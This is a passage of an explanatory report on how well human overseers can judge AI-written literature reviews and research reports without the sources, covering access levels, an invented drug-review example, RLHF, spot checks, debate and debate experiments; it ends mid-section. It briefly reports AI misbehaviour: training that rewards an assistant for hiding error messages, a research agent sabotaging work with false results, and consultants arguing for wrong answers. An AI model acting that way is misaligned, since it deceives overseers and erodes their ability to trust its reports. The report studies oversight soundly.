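# Can human overseers evaluate AI-written syntheses without access to the underlying sources?

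## What a reviewer needs to see, and for which errors

A synthesis combines and condenses several sources, as in a literature review, a summary or a research report. AI systems now write all of these. The most ambitious are deep research reports, which are long, cited documents that an AI agent produces after searching the web or the scientific literature by itself. The human overseer is the person who then approves the text, grades it or acts on it. Examples include a hospital pharmacist who decides whether to stock a drug based on an AI-written review, and a paid rater who picks the better of two reports so that a company can train its next model.

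The Academy of Medical Sciences, in *How can evidence best inform policy?*, a joint project with the Royal Society, defines evidence synthesis as bringing together information from a range of sources and disciplines to inform debates and decisions. This covers everything from a full systematic review to a quick summary for an emergency. In a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence ask for human oversight of any AI involved, and for full reporting wherever AI makes or suggests a judgement. They also hold the people who produce the synthesis ultimately responsible for it.

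Oversight of that kind needs a person who can tell a good synthesis from a bad one, but often that person cannot read its sources. There may be too many of them, or they may be too long, behind paywalls, or confidential, as unpublished trial reports and patient files usually are. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a project on fact-checking deep research reports, write that one report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that one hard statement can take hours to settle. At two hours each, two hundred statements would take ten forty-hour weeks, which is too long for anyone who has to make a decision within days.

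In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) illustrated scalable oversight, the problem of producing a good training signal for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, with the example of a model that summarises an entire sub-field of science. Grading its summary would take a person a huge amount of time and expertise. The grader could judge something easier instead, such as the accuracy of individual sentences, but Wu and colleagues warned that such substitutes usually match the real goal less closely.

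### Primary and secondary evidence

Primary evidence is the record closest to the matter in question, such as patient data, experiment logs, or an original document. Secondary evidence is someone else's account of that record. The same document can be primary or secondary, depending on the question being asked.

Whether a source is primary depends on the question being checked. A paper reporting a clinical trial is a primary source for checking whether a literature review describes the published trials correctly, because it is what the investigators published. But it is a secondary source on what happened to the patients, since it is the investigators' account of the patients' records, written after they had decided which outcomes to report and how to account for patients who dropped out. An assurance that someone "checked the primary sources" therefore means little unless the reader knows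 which question they were checking.

Huang and colleagues give a real example of how this goes wrong. A deep research report stated that some researchers train dedicated reward models (programs that predict how highly people would rate an output) to judge long texts. The paper it cited does contain that statement, about another team's work, but that team had used existing language models as judges instead of training a reward model. A reviewer who checked only the cited paper would have accepted the sentence, and the automated checker that Huang and colleagues built did accept it.

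### Five degrees of access

The list below is ordered by how much of the evidence an overseer has, from least to most. The ordering and the grouping of errors that follows are this report's own.

1. The text with its reference list. Text-only review is review by someone who has this much and cannot open the sources. Such a reviewer can notice contradictions, sums that do not add up and claims that clash with what they already know, though there are formal limits to what anyone can infer from the text alone.
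2. Selected quotes. A person or a program picks passages from the sources and sets them beside the claims. A verified quote is an excerpt that software has matched word for word against the source before showing it to the reviewer. The match rules out made-up wording. It does nothing about context, since whoever picks the passage also decides what stays out.
3. The full cited documents, including the methods sections, footnotes and appendices that nobody would choose to quote.
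4. The wider literature: work that the synthesis does not cite, along with any later criticism, correction or retraction of the work that it does.
5. The underlying data and the process records. A process record consists of the searches, logs, code and intermediate notes that people or machines produce while making a study or a synthesis.

Overseers do not always gain these levels of access in order. A hospital may hold its own patient data but have no subscription to the journal. A software company may share every search its agent ran but be unable, for copyright reasons, to share the articles the agent read.

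Some procedures try to make up for missing access by bringing in someone who has it. In a debate, two informed parties argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single informed party argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In both, the judge depends on what the informed parties choose to present, so the closest match on the list is selected quotes, except that the informed parties also argue for an answer.

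An overseer who has access to every cited document but opens none of them is still doing text-only review. This risks over-reliance, the usual term for accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Opening the documents doesn't guarantee a correct judgment, since specialists who look things up in their own field still misjudge many claims.

### Five kinds of error in one paragraph

The following paragraph is invented, including the drug, the authors and the trials. It represents part of an AI-written review that a hospital committee has to approve.

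> Velotrine prevents migraine attacks in adults (Harker 2021). The benefit lasts a year after patients stop taking the drug (Lindqvist 2023). In a trial with 600 participants, patients on velotrine had 2.1 fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo (Osei 2022). An earlier dose-finding study found a similar reduction (Marchetti 2019).

It reads well. It is also wrong in five ways, and they call for quite different kinds of checking.

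Marchetti 2019 does not exist. This is a failure of citation existence, which concerns whether a cited work is real and correctly identified. The overseer cannot detect it from the sentence alone, but can search a public index for the title given in the reference list, without opening any source. This check takes little effort, but it catches only this kind of error. Huang and colleagues constructed a variant that is harder to catch by taking a sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil that cited two real papers and swapping the names. An index search would not reveal the swap, because both papers exist and are on the topic.

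The synthesis cites Lindqvist 2023 for a claim about patients who stopped taking velotrine. The paper exists but contains nothing about such patients. This is a failure of citation support, meaning that the cited work does not contain what the synthesis attributes to it. If the overseer asks for the passage behind the claim and receives the verified quote "Improvement persisted through week 52 of treatment," that one line is enough to reject the claim, because it shows that the patients were still taking the drug.

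Harker's paper supports a much narrower claim about prevention than the review makes. Harker enrolled women under 45 who had attacks every week and had already tried two other drugs. A quote from the results section ("velotrine reduced attack frequency compared with placebo") would seem to support the review's claim perfectly. The conditions of enrolment are in the methods section, so the overseer needs the full document. One of the errors that Huang and colleagues planted to test their annotators is of this type. The original sentence listed perseverance among several factors linked to the listening scores of 245 language learners. The altered sentence made it the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age.

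The fourth fault is an omission, which is relevant evidence that a synthesis leaves out, so that the whole misleads even if no sentence in it is false. The review leaves out Brandt's 2024 trial, which found no difference between velotrine and placebo in 1,400 patients. Correcting the other errors would make every sentence in the paragraph accurate, but the paragraph would still give the committee the wrong idea of the drug. Grading sentence by sentence, the stand-in that worried Wu and colleagues, cannot catch an omission.

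That leaves the sentence about Osei, which copies the published figure exactly. The error is in the trial's analysis. Osei's analysts dropped 70 patients who had quit because of side effects, and most of the benefit disappears when those patients are included. The paper doesn't mention that they were dropped, so an overseer could read it carefully and still miss the error.

| Kind of error | In the example | Access that first exposes it | What the overseer finds |
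|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Marchetti 2019 | Text with its reference list | No index contains the title |
| Claim its source does not support | Benefit lasts a year after stopping (Lindqvist) | Selected quotes | The passage concerns patients still on the drug |
| Distorted or over-general claim | Prevents attacks "in adults" (Harker) | Full cited documents | The trial enrolled a narrow group of women |
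| Omission | Brandt's trial is missing | Wider literature | A larger trial found no effect |
| Faithful report of an unsound source | 2.1 fewer migraine days (Osei) | Underlying data and process records | Analysts left out 70 patients |

The example was built so that each error takes a further level of access to detect. In practice, the level needed for a given error varies. A neurologist on the committee might remember Brandt's trial and spot the omission from the text alone, or the process record might show that the AI agent found the trial and discarded it. If Osei's paper is later retracted, a reviewer can learn of the problem from the wider literature without seeing the patient data. Quotes are probably the least dependable level, because a badly chosen excerpt can make an unsupported claim look sound.

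A source can also be sound when published and later go out of date. Huang and colleagues found an example in an older collection of scientific claims. A 2011 study supports the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Later studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, which a reviewer could not learn from even a careful reading of the 2011 paper.

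For this reason, Huang and colleagues object to the common shortcut of testing each claim against its own citation. The shortcut skips claims that carry no citation, which are often the ones an AI system has put together from several documents. It also treats support from one text as scientific consensus. Under their stricter standard, a sentence counts as supported only if at least one source backs all of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. To apply that standard, a reviewer needs access to the wider literature from the start.

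They also sort errors differently. Their list has 22 types in three groups, according to whether the AI system went wrong in collecting evidence, analysing it or generalising from it. That works for someone repairing the system, but for an overseer it groups together errors that take very different amounts of work to find. A fabricated source and omitted counter-evidence both count as collection errors, yet an overseer with an index can expose the fabrication in a minute, while finding the missing evidence may take days of reading.

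### Why this matters in training

Developers train many AI systems on human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss a type of error, this training does not correct it.

Suppose a rater compares two drafts of the velotrine paragraph that differ only in the last reference, which is real in one draft and invented in the other. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the probability that the rater prefers a draft depends on how much better it looks to them. If the rater looks nothing up, the drafts look equally good, so the probability is one half and the invented reference is not penalized. An omission can even be rewarded, because a draft that mentions Brandt's trial has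 to hedge, and a rater may well prefer the draft with the cleaner story.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, illustrate the mechanism with an AI assistant that installs software. A user compares two runs. The installation fails in both, but in one the assistant redirects the error message to where the user never sees it. The user prefers that run, so training rewards the concealment. They also give an everyday example that is closer to the subject of this report, in which people give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages that the system read.

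Developers of research agents can collect ratings far more carefully than that. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, hired 16 annotators with at least a master's degree. For each of more than 5,000 questions, at least three annotators read two reports in full and chose the better one, considering how well it answered the question and how useful, complete and coherent it was. Annotators were also told to check whether citations supported the surrounding claims, and reports with evident factual errors had been screened out beforehand. But the suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair left time to open only a few links.

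Lv and colleagues then use the annotators' choices between reports to train a second model, which writes a scoring rubric for each new question. Part of this model's reward is +1 if its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the other one, and −1 if it does not. A criterion aimed at errors that the annotators never noticed gains nothing from this part of the reward. An AI judge applies the finished rubrics, and its scores become the reward for the agent that writes reports. The one complete rubric that Lv and colleagues print is for a report on network failures. Its thirteen criteria cover such things as structure, tone and troubleshooting advice. One deducts points for technical errors, but none mentions citations.

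*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) points out that human assessment is too expensive at the scale training requires, so reward models and AI judges take over. This does not by itself remove the problem, because a judge model that receives only two reports is also doing text-only review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, observes that a report can score well on quality while its individual citations remain unverifiable.

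Some developers add a reward that does not depend on anyone's impression of the text. *Thomson* (2026) describes a training set-up in which a language model extracts claims from the report, and further checks compare them with an evidence source and with one another. These checks could catch the sentence about Lindqvist. They would miss the omission of Brandt's trial, because there is no claim about it to extract, and they would pass the figure from Osei's paper, because it is exactly what Osei published.

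## What can be inferred from the text alone

A reviewer who can't open the sources can still learn something from a synthesis, provided that good and bad ones read differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the exact relation. Call a synthesis faithful if it reports its sources accurately and leaves out nothing that would change its conclusion. Then:

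> odds that it is faithful, after reading = odds before reading × P(text | faithful) / P(text | unfaithful)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this text would be from a faithful synthesis with how probable it would be from an unfaithful one. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and even a careful reading should not change the reviewer's estimate of whether the synthesis is faithful.

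Reading a report without its sources can lower confidence in it much more than it can raise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of an AI system's reports are faithful, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Contradictions occur in 20% of the unfaithful reports and, as harmless slips, in 2% of the faithful ones. If a reviewer searches a report and finds no contradiction, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. The odds rise to 4.9 to 1, and the probability that the report is faithful rises from 80% to about 83%. If the reviewer finds a contradiction, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability falls to about 29%.

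Now suppose the reviewer checks the report against its sources instead, and that 95% of faithful reports pass (reviewers sometimes misread a paper) along with 20% of unfaithful ones. A faithful report is then 4.75 times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one, so a pass raises the same prior to odds of 19 to 1 that the report is faithful. The chance that an approved report is unfaithful is one in twenty, compared with about one in six after text-only review.

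A clean text can also become weaker evidence of faithfulness over time. If training rewards whatever raters like, contradictions will become rarer in unfaithful reports too. Some features that raters like can even be evidence against a report. Suppose 60% of the reports that leave out an awkward trial read as clear and confident, against 40% of those that include it. A confident tone is then only two thirds as common in the faithful reports, and it should lower the reviewer's estimate that a report is faithful from 80% to about 73%.

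### Errors that show in the text

The clearest sign of an error is a contradiction, such as an abstract that gives 600 participants above a table whose groups add up to 630. Some numbers are impossible on their own. If 20 patients each counted their migraine days in whole days, the average can't be 3.47, because the total would then be 69.4, which isn't a whole number. A drug also can't remove 2.1 migraine days a month from patients who had only 1.5 to begin with.

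Reviewers can also compare claims with what they already know. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure label from the philosophy of science. ChatGPT replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The label alone shows that this is wrong. Magnus concludes that a ridiculous claim is a reason to distrust a chatbot's output, but a plausible one is no reason to believe it, because chatbots produce guesses and reports in the same tone. His examples come from an early model. Such obvious errors are presumably rarer now, and if so, their absence is weaker evidence that the output is accurate.

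A missing caveat is harder to interpret. A careful member of the hospital committee might notice that the velotrine paragraph never mentions side effects or describes the people in Harker's trial. That is a good reason to ask questions, but the committee can't tell from the omission whether Harker's paper contains a restriction, or what it is. Caveats that do appear aren't very reassuring either, since an AI system can add "further research is needed" to any synthesis.

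### Goldman's novice and the AI author

When the text doesn't settle the matter, a reviewer can try judging the author. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. He was responding to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed and listed five sources of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An overseer could try each of these on an AI author. In the formula above, all except the arguments bear mainly on the prior odds.

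To judge an argument directly, a novice has to know that its premises are true. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't establish its truth and exoteric if they can, and he points out that this depends on the novice's situation. A prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130 is esoteric now, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. Access to the sources can also make an esoteric statement exoteric for an overseer. A committee needs the paper to establish that Lindqvist's patients were still taking velotrine, but its members don't need medical training to see it there. Even with the paper, most of the committee may be unable to tell whether a trial's statistical analysis was sound.

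A novice who can't assess the premises can still watch how two experts debate. If one keeps answering objections and the other can't, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. An overseer reading a single report has no debate to watch and can judge only the report's style. Goldman already considered style a doubtful sign of expertise, because well-coached witnesses also sound fluent, and Magnus argues that language models make this sign worthless. People who learn to write like physicists usually pick up some physics, but a model can produce the style without the knowledge.

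Human experts' interests matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI author has no financial stake in a drug company, but its training on human ratings works much like a bias, and one that may be common to all the AI authors an overseer could consult. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field harder to deal with than one person's, because asking others in the field won't expose it. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what novices should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which of them are, and suggests that this is our usual situation.

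Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because the people who award a degree vouch that its holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark score, but its value depends on what the graders could see. If they read the reports without opening the sources, a high score is evidence that the reports read well, but not that they represent the sources accurately.

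Agreement between experts is where Goldman brings in Bayes' rule. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the ratio for X alone multiplied by this:

> P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's opinion adds no evidence to X's. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, but the same holds for someone who follows X only 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

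A second AI system's agreement could add little evidence if the two systems are not independent. Suppose a system includes a claim in its report 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds and sees the claim in one report should be 75% confident that it is true. If a second, independent system of the same quality also includes the claim, the reader's confidence should rise to 90%. But suppose the second system learned from much the same text and its searches return the same papers, so that it repeats the first system's claim 95% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The reader's confidence should then rise to only 78%. Goldman says a second opinion can be properly independent if the person giving it has separate evidence or critically examines the first person's reasons. A second AI system that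 opened the cited papers itself would qualify, at least when judging whether those papers support the report's claims.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. A mechanic's customers don't need to understand engines to notice that their cars run again. But Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that when new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a hospital might learn over some years whether velotrine helps its patients, but still not know whether the review described the trials correctly, since a bad review can reach a true conclusion. So someone with access to the sources has to compile the track record. It may also go out of date quickly because, as Magnus notes, developers keep changing their models, and a model's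 accuracy varies with the topic and even with the wording of the question.

Levy's broader objection is that a novice needs expertise to apply any of Goldman's criteria in a live dispute. To judge whether agreement among climate scientists is groupthink, for example, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. Levy concludes that the criteria help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but do little for someone who doesn't know which sources to trust first. This seems right to me for an overseer of AI, though incomplete and less discouraging than it sounds.

 

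Often what the overseer lacks is the documents, and a person with no special training can compare a sentence with the passage it cites.

Other philosophers think that novices need less evidence. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that a hearer has some reason to believe a claim merely because someone has made it, unless there are grounds for doubt. Goldman replies with the example of a man resting in his parked car with his eyes closed who hears someone nearby describe the passing traffic. The man has reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Magnus doubts that this default trust extends to chatbots at all, because trust in testimony presupposes a sincere speaker, and chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense to be sincere about. He also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has only a model of language and doesn't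 consult the works it cites. That fairly described the chatbots he tested, but deep research agents search for documents and open them. Even so, to an overseer, a summary of a paper the agent read can look just like one it guessed from the title. The process record would show whether the agent opened the paper.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

An obvious compromise is to check a few claims against the sources and trust the rest if those turn out well. Take a report with 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer who checks 20 at random. The probability that all 20 are correct is

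> (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

so the reviewer has about a 66% chance of meeting at least one error. If the report contains a single wrong claim, and it happens to be the one that decides the matter, the chance is 20 in 200, or 10%.

A reviewer who recognises only 60% of the errors they come across has about a 47% chance of catching at least one of the ten. The table also gives the probability that the report is faithful if a check finds no errors, assuming that this probability was 80% before the check and that the reviewer never faults a correct claim.

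| What would be wrong with an unfaithful report | Chance that 20 checks expose it | Probability that the report is faithful after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong claims, reviewer recognises every error | 66% | 92% |
| 10 wrong claims, reviewer recognises 60% of errors | 47% | 88% |
| 1 decisive wrong claim, reviewer recognises every error | 10% | 82% |
| An omission, with every claim correct | 0% | 80% |

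At two hours a claim, 20 checks take a forty-hour week. The reviewer would have to check 51 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors, and 190 for the same chance of finding the decisive one. They can improve these odds by choosing which claims to check. If the text shows that the conclusion depends on 40 of the claims, and the decisive error is among them, checking 20 of those 40 at random gives a 50% chance of finding it.

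Checking the review's claims doesn't help detect an omission such as Brandt's trial, even if the reviewer checks all 200. The claims are just as likely to pass with the omission as without it, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. To sample for omissions, the reviewer would need a list of relevant trials compiled independently of the review. They could then draw trials from that list and check whether the review mentions them.

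### The case for debate

Random checks mostly land on correct claims, but an informed opponent could go straight to a wrong one, or to a trial that the synthesis left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to do this. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. One of the paper's examples is a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, of which the judge would see only the small parts that the debaters chose to reveal.

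The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge is modeled as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the question. If one party presents an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be far larger and includes problems that would take exponentially many steps.

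The debaters narrow the dispute step by step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but it works equally well on a literature review. Suppose Alice says that 40 of 64 listed trials found a benefit, and the true number is 30. She has to say how many of the 40 are in the first half of the list and how many are in the second. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After six rounds they are arguing about one trial, so the judge only has to open one paper.

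The judge must be able to open the evidence the debaters cite. Irving and colleagues explicitly assume that debaters can't falsify what they reveal, and note that two parties can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In their small test with images of handwritten digits, debate raised an automated judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them. With documents, verified quotes would take the place of the pixels. The debaters also need access to sources. Bob can bring up Brandt's trial only if he has searched beyond the review's reference list, and neither side can expose Osei's missing patients without the trial data.

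The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or the better one may tell lies that the other can't refute. A debate follows a single line of argument, whereas a synthesis has to weigh many pieces of evidence together. Irving and colleagues were unsure that their method of narrowing the dispute would give the right result when the pieces don't simply add up. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) found that under the original theory the honest side might need exponentially many steps of computation to make its case. They designed protocols in which it needs only polynomially many, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters, mentions a possible obstacle on harder questions, obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that the honest side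 can't identify the flaw.

In a more recent paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere consider an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work by producing false results. Their argument that debate training could make the agent safe requires it to be "mostly honest" rather than perfectly honest, but also requires a setting that tolerates some errors. The argument therefore does not apply to a decision that depends on a single claim.

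### The case for supervising the process

Another approach is to supervise how the AI system produces a synthesis instead of grading the finished text. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for Ought, a research organisation that was working on AI tools for reasoning. They argue that when nobody can observe whether a result is right, the main way to judge it is to ask whether each step was right. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before they had seen it work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Supervising steps also gives an AI system less opportunity to game a measure that can't distinguish good results from those that only seem good.

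In one worked example, a system reviews the literature on whether to take iron supplements. It clarifies the question and searches for candidate papers. It then checks whether each study's participants resemble the person asking, whether the study is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, it broadens the question and starts again.

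Such a procedure could expose several faults in the velotrine paragraph. Brandt's trial should appear among the search results, and a supervisor could ask why the system dropped it. Answering the question about participants would show that Harker studied a narrow group of women. According to Ought, the approach depends on whether people can break long tasks into short ones that make sense independently, which experiments on task decomposition have since partly tested.

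Supervising an AI's work step by step requires access to the material each step used. In mathematics this is easy, since a line of a proof or calculation usually follows from the lines above it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step produced a more reliable reward model than feedback on final answers, but says it is unknown how far the result extends beyond mathematics. In a literature review, the evidence for a step is in the study. A log entry that reads "risk of bias: low" looks the same whether or not the agent read the methods section, so a supervisor who approves it without opening the study is still reviewing only the text.

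## Experiments in which the judge never sees the source

Debate should help an uninformed judge if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and since 2022 several research groups have tested whether it does. Their experiments share a basic design in which a judge answers a question about a long text without reading it. One or two parties who have the text argue for particular answers and may quote from it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

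Most of the early experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They mainly used its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long, because judges can't work out invented events from general knowledge. The researchers cut the four answer options to two, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time. They also favoured hard questions. The later studies of this kind kept questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

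### Two early null results

The first results were disappointing. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and defend one of the two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three short excerpts as support. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds for each question and could skim the story in that time, so they weren't completely cut off from the source.

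Depending on the round, these judges saw the story alone, the story with excerpts, or the story with both excerpts and arguments. They did best with excerpts and no arguments. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts added, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. They were also more likely to choose the answer with more excerpts attached, by about four percentage points for each extra excerpt. Readers might similarly favour a report because it has many citations.

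The follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, as in a real debate, composed by ten writers. The researchers kept the best 16 judges from a pilot group of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, again with the story available. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers penalised wrong answers more heavily, judges abstained more often, and the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without them (13.7%). The arguments made no statistically significant difference to any of these results.

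One question from this experiment, about an alien ship's main concern, shows how a genuine quote can support a false answer. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. Writers on both sides quoted the ship's remark that its masters "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer inferred from it that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The other correctly pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quote can prove that something is missing from a text, so the judge would have to search the story to check.

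In both experiments, the arguers had only a small advantage because the judge could consult the story too. Reading the arguments also left the judge less time to read the story. The results are therefore weak evidence about judges who have no access to the source.

### Skilled debaters and a judge who sees only quotes

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* withheld the story from judges and found that debate helped them. Nineteen people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from the debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could together quote at most about 1.8% of a story per round.

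After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The scoring rule was:

> score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who stops immediately scores −0.15 after putting 90% on the right answer, −3.3 after putting 90% on the wrong one, and −1 after putting 50% on each. Under this rule, judges do best on average if they report what they really believe and stop when they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

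For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time. The consultant had twice as much space per round as each debater, so that the judge could receive as much text and as many quotes as in a debate. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that the best possible score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

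Debates were also shorter than consultancies, and judges saw less of the story in them, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. The researchers suggest that having an opponent makes unquoted claims more informative. If one debater says something false, the other can object, so a claim that draws no objection is more likely to be true. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to keep asking for quotes.

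Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were defending the right answer, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they believed about 88% of those consultants. A judge was therefore 2.2 times (0.88/0.40) as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. For debate, the ratio is about 5.3 (0.84/0.16). If right and wrong answers were equally likely to begin with, an accepted answer would be right about 69% of the time after consultancy and 84% after debate.

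The researchers then went through the mistakes. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The quotes the judge did see were genuine, so this is a small, deliberate case of omission. In debate, an opponent could produce the missing passage, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgement, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each condition, and one mistake could have several causes.

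Even in debates, judges who gave an answer a probability of 95% or more were right only 88% of the time.

Debate's ten-point advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the calculation treats the sessions as independent although many of them involved the same people. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, so some of the difference could come from changes in who took part. They controlled for this only partly. They also tried GPT-4, then a leading model, as debater and consultant, and found no benefit from debate (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). This weakness in a 2023 model is little evidence about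 current models.

### AI debaters and persuasive consultants

A year later, stronger models argued well enough for debate to help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo in its main tests, with three rounds of argument and at most 900 words in total. Software labelled each quote as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. The 21 human judges had passed a training and testing phase.

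The table lists their results beside those of the 2023 experiment. Its last column shows how well a judge could do with the full story.

| Experiment | Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (other readers) |
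| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate may fall further short of reading the story than the middle row suggests, because Khan and colleagues didn't test people with the full story. They took the 89% from QuALITY, where readers had answered a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all those readers had got right, so they expected people with the story to score at least 89%. If people with the story would score 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap between guessing from the question and reading the story. For the AI judges, whom the researchers did test with the story, debate closed about 60% of the gap.

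When Khan and colleagues selected the consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became less accurate, because the selection helped consultants more when they were wrong than when they were right. This is the most worrying result for anyone who reads a report by a single AI system. In debate, the same kind of selection made judges more accurate, because it made both debaters more persuasive but helped the one with the right answer more.

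Khan and colleagues also tested what the quotes contributed by showing AI judges only the arguments, only the quotes, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes made the judges less accurate, as it may have done for the crowdworkers in 2022. They kept the arguments in their main tests because people find them more natural to read.

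### When the judge has the same information

An informed opponent might help by supplying evidence the judge lacks or by reasoning better about evidence they both have. To separate these effects, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine tasks, with AI models in every role. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic, science and images, everyone had the same material.

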